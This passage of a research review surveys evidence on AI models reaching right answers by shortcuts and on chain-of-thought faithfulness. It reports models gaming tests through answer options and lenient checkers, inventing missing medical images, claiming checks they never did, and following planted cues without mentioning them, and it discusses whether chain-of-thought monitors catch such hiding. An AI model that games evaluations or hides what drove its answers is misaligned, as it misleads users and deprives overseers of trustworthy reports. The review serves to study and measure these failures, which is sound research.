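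A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a small OLMo-3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps, otherwise identically but with one rewarded by the lenient checker and the other by isomorphic verification. With the lenient checker, the model's scores on the two checks began to diverge around step 250 and differed by about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by the end. With isomorphic verification, the difference stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that training with a flawed checker can teach a model to use shortcuts, although it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

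The model answers only once in this test, so a failure can't come from the renamed puzzle being harder or less familiar. However, the method requires an answer that a program can apply to a new case, such as a rule or code. It can also miss a list that identifies each train by its cars, because renaming leaves the cars' colours and lengths unchanged. Detecting such a list would require new trains.

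### Removing the answer options

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but the options give models information that people rarely include in their own questions. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options, to measure how much this information helps.

Some of the benefit is plain luck. If a model answers a share $A_{\text{free}}$ of the questions correctly without options and guesses at random on the rest, it should score $A_{\text{free}}+(1-A_{\text{free}})/k$ when there are $k$ options. Raman and colleagues define *exploitation* as the excess over this,

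$$E=A_{\text{options}}-\left(A_{\text{free}}+\frac{1-A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right).$$

OpenAI's o3 answered 77% of the questions correctly without answer options, so guessing randomly among four options on the rest would have raised its score to 83%. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. Among models with more than about 50 billion parameters, the options typically added 30 to 40 points, uncorrected for guessing.

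Reasoning models were sometimes right with the options and wrong without them because they made a small slip and then picked the option closest to their result. This innocent explanation accounted for only about 23% of such cases. Models could also beat chance when they saw the options without the question, and every reasoning model did this better than every ordinary model.

In another version, "no other option is correct" sometimes replaced the right answer. A model that had worked out the answer should then choose the new option. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 58% of these cases. It rarely chose this option when the right answer was present, so it was not simply biased toward the new option.

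Using the answer options can be a valid method. If a question asks which of 2, 3, 4 and 5 solves $x^3+x=30$, trying each one proves that the answer is 3. But success on such questions doesn't show that the model could solve the equation without a list of candidates. Some of the measured gap may also come from grading, because the program that compared free-form answers with the key may have rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form.

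Making the wrong options harder didn't reliably help. Models could still beat chance from the options alone on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. For models that can answer without further reasoning, Raman and colleagues recommend having them reason before showing them the options. This doesn't work well for reasoning models, which can start reasoning again once they see the options. The ICML summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* also reports that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents the mistake it made, so testers can't rely on that choice to diagnose the error.

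### Removing the image

Some medical benchmarks show a model an X-ray or a photograph and ask for a diagnosis. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from questions published by two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). GPT-5's scores were:

| Questions | Number | With images (%) | Without images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
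| NEJM | 743 | 80.9 | 67.6 |
| NEJM questions that need the image | 175 | 66.3 | 37.7 |

The JAMA result is weak evidence of a shortcut because those questions describe the patient's history and symptoms, and clinicians who reviewed the benchmark judged that the text is often enough to answer them. The last row is stronger evidence because clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer those 175 questions from the text. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which is the best response when the image is missing.

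GPT-5 again got much of the missing information from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, its score without images fell from 37.7% to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. With the images, the same change made the questions easier and raised its score to 90.9%.

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Gu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions by substituting an image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they take as a sign that models rely on learned associations between images and answers instead of interpreting the image. But the scores also show that GPT-5 used the image on at least 35% of the questions. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so it could get only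 one of them right, and its two scores could add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have got at least 35% of the questions right in both versions. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

Newer models still do well without images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. The models often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description, so a correct answer could rest on an invented X-ray. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

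A vision-language model can ignore the image with little penalty in training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proves that if the image adds little information once the question is known, the best model that ignores images has a training loss only slightly higher than the best model overall. More data of the same kind wouldn't widen that gap.

With the image removed, GPT-5.1 scored lower when testers said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when they didn't mention that it was missing. Benchmark designers often tell models that the image is missing and ask for a guess to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some.

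Asadi and colleagues propose discarding every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of the questions from MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the procedure also discards questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Three models guessing at random among five options would remove $1-0.8^3=49\%$ of the questions even if every question needed its image. GPT-5.1's score after filtering is below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the filter kept questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

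### Moving to a new distance

An explanation can also fail when the conditions change, even if the result it explains was correct. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism" and studied it in AI agents that ran their own physics simulations. The agents simulated a detector in ice that records flashes of light from passing particles. Muons leave long straight tracks, while electrons produce compact showers of other particles. The agents had to determine whether the arrival times of the light could distinguish the two.

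One known way to tell muons from electrons is to measure the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. At 10 metres from the detector, this share averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. In three of the five runs where the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, got no hints about what to measure, it instead calculated the share arriving in the first 20–25% of each event's total duration. At 10 metres this also separated the particles well, but electrons had the higher share, at 0.92 compared with 0.69 for muons. The agent attributed this to compact electron showers concentrating their light at the very start.

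That explanation is wrong, as the one-nanosecond measurement shows. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. Suppose nearly all the light arrives within 10 nanoseconds. If the last photon arrives at 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains almost all the light, but if the last photon arrives at 20 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 5 and contains much less. At 25 metres both particles produced only about four photons per event, and the difference disappeared (0.51 for each).

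In other runs the agent stated a rule that its own results contradicted. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that light from electrons is more spread out in time than light from muons at every distance it tested. Its measurements showed this at 10 metres (5.7 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.7 for muons) but not at 20 metres (9.1 and 10.3).

Eulig found a correct result with a wrong mechanism in 4 of 20 Claude runs and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini models. The abstract of *Position* on the ICML website gives 4 of 8 for Gemini, but the full paper counts one of those runs as an ordinary failure because its result was close to chance when Eulig recalculated it.

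These numbers are too small to estimate how common the problem is. In five of the 20 Claude runs, the instructions included the correct measurement, and Claude used it properly in all five. Eulig classified the runs alone, and one of the contradictions was probably noise. In that run, Gemini's rule failed at 25 metres, but the expected order returned when Eulig combined the data from all runs. Eulig claims only that the problem occurs, and the study establishes that.

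Eulig proposes deriving a prediction from an agent's explanation and testing it at a distance the agent didn't use to support that explanation. This test caught four of the seven cases. It missed the three runs with the wrong time window because those agents had noticed that their method worked less well as distance increased and had limited their claims to match. Catching these runs required comparing the agents' explanation with the one-nanosecond measurement, and an evaluator would know to use that measurement only if the correct method was already established.

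### Other reasons for failing a changed question

A changed question may be harder than the original, less familiar or unclear, which can make the results misleading. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a much-cited study of school arithmetic, is an example. It used templates to build new versions of known problems with different names and numbers. In one version, which added a clause that was supposed to be irrelevant, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Apple's summary of the study suggests that language models can't perform genuine logical reasoning and instead replicate steps from their training data.

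A 2026 rerun, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, found a similar drop at first, including for Claude Opus 4.6. But many of the added clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as one stating that three of a basketball player's baskets were actually worth two points instead of three. A second model, GPT-5.5, classified only 117 of the 945 added clauses as irrelevant. On those questions, the models' scores fell by zero to two points, which is indistinguishable from no drop. Apple hadn't released its own questions with added clauses, so the rerun can't show that they had the same fault. It does show that testers need to check whether a changed question still has a clear right answer.

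Making the question easier removes another explanation. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon maroon.

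They also rewrote some of the easy puzzles in a new setting with the same logic, such as football fans who switch teams. If a model fails the easy puzzle but solves the rewritten one, it can do the reasoning, and the resemblance to the famous puzzle must have misled it. For 64 puzzles, four of the nine models scored as follows:

| Model | Original (%) | Easy version (%) | Easy version in a new setting (%) |
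|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, so recall of the famous puzzles explains part of the failure. But o1 regained only 9 of the 27 points it had lost. The most capable model tested, o3, lost no points on the easy versions, and newer models may do better still.

o1 also gave a correct answer to the easy chameleon puzzle for a bad reason. It adapted the proof that the original is impossible, found that the proof no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that a single colour must be possible. That doesn't follow, because an outcome can be impossible for some other reason.

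Researchers can also test whether a model has the skills that the change requires. In one type of analogy problem, a model sees letters change according to a pattern and must apply that pattern to other letters, using a shuffled alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) first tested whether models could name the next letter in the shuffled alphabet, and they usually could. But *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes models' failures on these problems to trouble with counting positions in a long list. When GPT-4 could run code to do the counting, it performed at roughly human level. The problems evidently required counting as well as understanding the new alphabet.

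The specific wrong answer a model gives can be the best evidence that it used a shortcut. Suppose a model using a shortcut fails a changed question 90% of the time, and a model using a sound method fails 30% of the time because the question is harder. A failure then triples the odds that the model used the shortcut rather than the sound method. Now suppose models using the shortcut give one particular wrong answer 80% of the time, and models using the sound method give it only 2% of the time. That answer multiplies the odds by 40. On the full set of 97 easy puzzles, 22 of o1's 39 wrong answers came with a solution nearly identical to that of the original puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of error in 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

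A pass is harder to interpret, because the shortcut may also work on the new question. A pupil who cancels digits would pass if the teacher followed 16/64 with 26/65. Each pass rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed on that question, so a tester needs several changes, each aimed at a different shortcut. Even then, the tester learns which inputs are enough for a correct answer, but not what the model does internally. *MedQA-MM* (2026) makes this distinction for medical questions, where 13 open-model setups averaged 62.6% with all the information and 54.0% with the text alone.

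### Whether wrong reasoning is harmless when the answer is right

These experiments show that a method matters even when it gets the right answers on a test. A lenient checker would have accepted GPT-5 nano's lists on 74% of the hardest train puzzles, but a list is useless for any train that isn't on it. High scores on multiple-choice questions overstate how well models answer without options, as they would have to when diagnosing patients. Eulig accepts that checking results is enough when a system will be used under the same conditions it was tested in. It isn't enough for a scientific explanation, because people want to apply the explanation to untested conditions.

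None of the experiments compared correct answers based on sound reasoning with those based on flawed reasoning, using equally difficult changed questions, so they don't show how much more often flawed reasoning fails. The train puzzles come close to this comparison, but reasoning counts as a shortcut there only because it fails the renamed puzzle, so the perfect link between shortcuts and failure holds by definition.

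Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that they hadn't supplied, repeating each request 200 times. It diagnosed a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could diagnose cancer without an image. A benchmark that always supplies the image would not detect this problem.

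## Evidence from chain-of-thought experiments: whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Changing a question can reveal that a model used a shortcut, but not whether its chain of thought mentioned the shortcut. To find out, researchers add a cue likely to influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They also edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and look for answers that contradict each other.

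These experiments measure faithfulness, so a model can pass by accurately describing a bad method. For example, a model that writes "the answer key in the file says C, so I will choose C" accurately reports how it chose its answer, even though it did not work out the problem.

### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced cue tests in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these changed models' answers without ever being mentioned in the reasoning.

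Young's version works as follows. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without a cue. It then gets the same question with a cue that points to a randomly chosen wrong option. If it switches to that option, Young counts the cue as having influenced the answer, and a judge decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges this. The result is

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all influenced answers}}.$$

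If a cue changes 20 out of 100 answers and the model acknowledges the cue in five of those 20, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. This rate excludes the 80 answers that the cue didn't change.

Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of cue to test two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the answers that the cue influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the cue, were longer than the faithful ones, so detailed reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer.

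Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, and measured acknowledgment in two ways. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other method was a search for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes", with a panel of three models to decide the remaining cases. For the five cues that consist of added text, the results were:

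| Cue | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
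| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The models' reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that the rest of it didn't depend on the professor's opinion. Reasoning that mentions the opinion and then supports the same answer on other grounds discloses the cue, but not how much it mattered. The results depend heavily on whether such reasoning counts as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by phrases and panel (98.9%) but seventh by Claude's verdicts (68.3%).

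Claude judged that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of cues, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that the new judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same cues and judge.

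Some of the answers counted as influenced by a cue may also have changed by chance. Suppose a cue appears to change 20% of a model's answers, but the model would have switched to the same option 4% of the time after any small change to the prompt. Then a fifth of the changed answers had nothing to do with the cue, so there was no influence for the written reasoning to mention.

Many reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a separate reply to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied 10,506 cases where a cue influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the cue only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of these cases and in neither text in 11.8%, so a user who read only the reply would miss most of the acknowledgments.

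Cue tests yield few usable cases in some newer models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less often than earlier models, and in some settings almost never, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on ...*. When clues influence only a handful of answers, the faithfulness rate calculated from those answers is very uncertain.

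### Cues that point to the right answer

Most cues in these tests point to a wrong option, because a model that gives the right answer might have found it without the cue. But cues that lead to correct answers are more relevant to this report. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may partly be because a model that can solve a puzzle without the hint has little to report.

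Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tried to exclude that possibility by choosing maths problems a model had just got wrong. They asked again with a hint that the user thought the answer was X, where X was the correct answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the correct answer and never mentioned the hint: 185 from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen-2.5-7B. In one case, Llama chose E without the hint, but with it wrote a smooth derivation of B that reads just like a real solution.

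However, when the models tried these problems again without the hint, they solved 59% of them. The original failure was often bad luck, so many of the derivations may have been genuine. To conclude that a model needed the hint, researchers would have to show that it fails repeatedly without it.

### Whether leaving out a cue makes reasoning unfaithful

An explanation can't mention everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests therefore confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. In their cue tests of three small models, at least 80% of the answers influenced by the cue came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then used other methods to examine these chains of thought, which cue tests would label unfaithful.

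In one experiment, researchers replaced each chain of thought with three dots and asked the model for the answer again. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the written reasoning had affected those answers.

They also generated 128 chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the cue. If $c$ of the $n$ chains that follow the cue also mention it, this is

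$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For the professor cue, Gemma 3 4B's average was close to 0.9 at 16 attempts ($k=16$), while the two other small models stayed below 0.5. For less conversational cues, such as an answer key in tags, more attempts hardly raised the average. Zaman and Srivastava take Gemma's rise as a sign that when its written reasoning didn't mention the cue, the reasoning was often just incomplete.

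This is weak evidence. A model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts at each question would also reach about 0.9 after 16 attempts, since $1-0.87^{16}=0.89$. Someone who read only one of its chains of thought would find no mention of the professor 87% of the time. The judge was also poor at recognising mentions. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

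Their strongest evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. The usual argument from cue tests, which the blogger nostalgebraist describes in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, is that a cue must reach the answer by some route other than the reasoning if the reasoning never mentions it. Mediation analysis tests this directly. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability that the model gives the cued answer after prompt $x$ and chain of thought $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the cue and the chain it leads to. Averaged over questions,

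$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

Suppose a model gives the cued answer 10% of the time with the original prompt and reasoning. If this rises to 30% when only the prompt contains the cue, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If it rises to 40% when the prompt has no cue but the reasoning comes from a prompt with the cue, the indirect effect is 30 points.

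The professor cue had an indirect effect above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought didn't mention the cue. This indirect effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect. When tags gave away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger.

A cue can therefore work through reasoning that never mentions it. In those cases the reasoning helps produce the answer, but it can still mislead the reader about why the model chose that answer. If a professor's opinion leads a model to collect arguments for C, and those arguments lead it to choose C, a reader will think the facts decided the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates these properties, noting that reasoning can be necessary for the answer and still omit something important from the prompt.

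As the criticism says, a rate of 25% doesn't mean that the other 75% of the reasoning is a sham. The rate is still a good measure of whether a reader would find out about an improper influence, though many purposes may not require even that much disclosure. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that consistent faithfulness is a very demanding standard and that a chain of thought is better seen as a scratchpad. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitoring models' chains of thought works better than monitoring only their actions, which can be true even if the reasoning leaves things out.

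### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also test the reasoning's influence on the answer without a cue. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. They cut its reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. In another experiment they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. For four of the tests, the results were:

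| Test | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Answers changed by cutting the reasoning (%) | Answers changed by a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

The last two columns are averages over the places where Lanham and colleagues cut or altered the text. On school science, the model would have given almost the same answers without its reasoning. Its algebra answers depended on the reasoning far more. On the logic test, the reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so reasoning can influence answers without being useful.

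Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This didn't raise accuracy, so the model wasn't benefiting just from having more text to process. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, so the original wording apparently didn't contain useful hidden information.

### Ignored or repaired

In one of the algebra questions, 30% of Huhulians own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model clearly used the altered figure. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

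If the model had still answered 7.2%, the result would have been ambiguous. It might have ignored the sentence, which would suggest that the written reasoning didn't produce the answer. Or it might have looked back at the question and corrected the mistake, which would suggest that it was using its reasoning carefully. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) takes unchanged answers after disrupted reasoning as a sign that answers don't always match the text, but that conclusion requires ruling out the possibility that the model corrected the error.

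Reasoning models often recover from changes to their written reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took 600 maths problems that nine such models had all solved. They altered each model's own reasoning at one of five points, in seven ways, and had the model continue eight times. In most settings, the models got the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations for nearly every problem.

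In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. So $500+N=9N-12$, and $N$ is 64. The researchers inserted a false statement that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. That would make $N$ equal to 61.25, which isn't a whole number. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem.

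The altered text evidently affected the models' later reasoning. Inserting an unrelated passage from Wikipedia made the reasoning at least 53% longer in every model, though the answers usually stayed right. Sentences expressing doubt became more common just after an alteration. When von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after text on an unrelated topic early in the reasoning, the share of logic problems that models mostly got right rose by about 20 percentage points.

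Rewording the reasoning without changing its content instead removed many of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from a normal 15% to about 8%, and accuracy fell more consistently than with any other alteration. Lanham and colleagues got a different result with an older model, which wrote about four sentences per question and had less opportunity to correct itself.

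A model that writes "Wait" is not always reconsidering its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cut chains of thought short to find the point after which the answer no longer changed. The text after that point had little or no effect on the answer, even when the model seemed to be challenging or rechecking its result.

Ordinary models also differ in how well they repair mistakes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models finish partly written solutions to school arithmetic problems, one of which stated that 9 × 4 = 15. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy to mistakes of this kind, and large models lost much less. If an evaluator counts every changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, small models that accept the error will look more faithful than large ones that correct it, and a model's faithfulness score could fall just because its arithmetic improved.

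*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) injects errors into a model's reasoning and follows what the model writes next, to find out whether the wrong reasoning constrains it. Suppose the injected error is 9 × 4 = 15. The text still describes how the model reached its answer if the model corrects the product to 36 in writing, but not if it continues from 36 without mentioning the error.

If altering the written reasoning changes the answer, this shows only that the model depends on the text. Experiments with shuffled arithmetic solutions showed that a model can depend on text that nobody could follow as an argument.

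### Contradictions without a planted cue

Cues and edits are artificial, so they don't show how often unfaithful reasoning occurs in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such reasoning with pairs of ordinary questions that need opposite answers.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to judge whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. It correctly answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. It gave the valid argument that the river is in India, north of the equator, and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, south of the equator. But it also wrongly answered "no" to the reversed question in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these wrong answers, it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully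 be south of each other.

A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt it. Judging from both answers, a tendency to say "no" seems likely to have contributed to the correct one as well as the wrong one, but neither chain of thought mentions it.

Arcuschin and colleagues made 4,834 pairs of this kind and collected ten answers to each question. To exclude random mistakes, they counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

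- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions on that topic, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on was the one for which this leaning gives the wrong answer.

By this standard, 13.5% of the pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini and 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were far lower for reasoning models: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly with a much larger budget, partly because the model invented reasons to answer questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

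Ambiguous questions can produce false contradictions. The contradiction rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers removed most of these questions. They estimate that about 2% of the material is still ambiguous, which would be nearly 100 pairs. That is too few to explain the 13.5% rate, but it could explain all of DeepSeek-R1's roughly 18 contradictory pairs and both of Claude's.

The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, so the written reasoning could be faithful even when the recalled facts are wrong. In a typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved only a change in the stated facts, such as a different release date for the same film. Faulty recall can't explain another 18%, in which the model stated the same facts but switched to a different argument.

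A test for inconsistent answers can detect an unfaithful explanation only if the model's real process sometimes produces them, so a low rate of inconsistency does not prove that the explanations are faithful. For example, a model might say it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 but actually use a different, reliable method. Its answers would be consistent, and the test would miss the false explanation.

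*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests a model's explanation of its choice by changing parts of the prompt. In one example, a model attributed its choice to the fame of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb*. The study also found cases in which the reasoning stated no false cause but left out an important part of the decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted what the model would do.

### Illogical shortcuts in competition mathematics

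Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for bad arguments behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard math contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer. A language model picked out the steps the written argument depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the step was clearly illogical and whether the solution admitted this. The researchers then reviewed the flagged solutions themselves.

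One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ there are positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for $n=1$. For $n=2$ it tried $a=1$ and $b=2$, which give 14, and found that no whole number $c$ works. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any $n$ of 2 or more. The answer, $n=1$, is correct, but the model had tested only one pair of values for $a$ and $b$ before ruling out every larger $n$.

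For each of three developers, the reasoning model took such shortcuts less often than the ordinary one. The researchers confirmed 14 more cases on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are not the whole explanation. When models tried the affected problems again, 65% of the solutions contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8% overall.

These solutions are clearly invalid, but whether they are also unfaithful depends on what the model was doing when it wrote them. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the strongest models call the same steps illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation. But people also find mistakes on rereading that they missed while writing. The claim of a "careful examination" is better evidence of unfaithfulness, since it describes work that appears nowhere in the text, although the model could have done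 some of it internally.

### Easy and hard cues

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can leave a cue out of its written reasoning only if it can use the cue without writing down any steps. If following the cue takes several steps of calculation, the model has to write them out, and a reader can see them.

Researchers tested Gemini models on graduate-level science questions with two kinds of cue. A simple cue put a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, while a complex cue gave a rule for calculating the wrong answer. In an example from a forum post by Dhoot, the rule is to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which stands for C. The models often followed simple cues without saying so. They chose the answer given by a complex cue little more often than they would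 have by chance, and when they followed the cue, they often wrote out the calculation.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated this with 11 models from six families, using 60 questions that each model could usually answer. They measured how often a model gave the cued answer without mentioning the cue, minus how often it gave that answer when there was no cue. For simple cues, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex cues, it was near zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. The largest difference for complex cues was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which was tested with a different type of complex cue. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex cues, but it almost always said so.

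The pattern is well supported, but the explanation is less certain. Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed written reasoning to work out various cues. Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers almost as well without writing anything, while most of the others could not. Models mostly did not hide their use of the cues they could work out silently, which suggests that need is not the whole explanation. Silent following never exceeded 30%, and it had no clear relationship with need. Models may show their working simply because the cue is a puzzle. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made models write out such steps, and warn that different training could undo this.

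Training may affect how a model responds to a planted answer. Some evidence comes from OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. After learning to imitate example solutions, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the planted one, and openly adopted the planted one. After further training on preferences between pairs of replies, it followed cues less often, but when it did, it was more likely to construct an argument for the planted answer and present it as its own. These results come from a single family of models, so other training may have different effects.

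"Easy" here describes the cue. The science questions were hard, but models still followed simple cues without mentioning them, because copying an answer takes no calculation. A memorised answer could work the same way. Hard questions therefore don't ensure faithful reasoning if an easy route to the answer exists.

An unfaithful explanation often does little harm when the question is easy. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning was less faithful on easier addition problems, which a model can solve reliably without writing out the steps.

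### Detecting unfaithful reasoning behind a single answer

Cue tests and edits give rates for a model as a whole, but a reader usually wants to know whether to trust one particular explanation. Angdembay and colleagues tested several ways to tell, using a public collection of 1,303 chains of thought from four models. Human annotators had labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
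|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 682 | 281 |
| Unfaithful | 107 | 233 |

By these labels, 14% of the correct answers and 45% of the incorrect ones had unfaithful reasoning.

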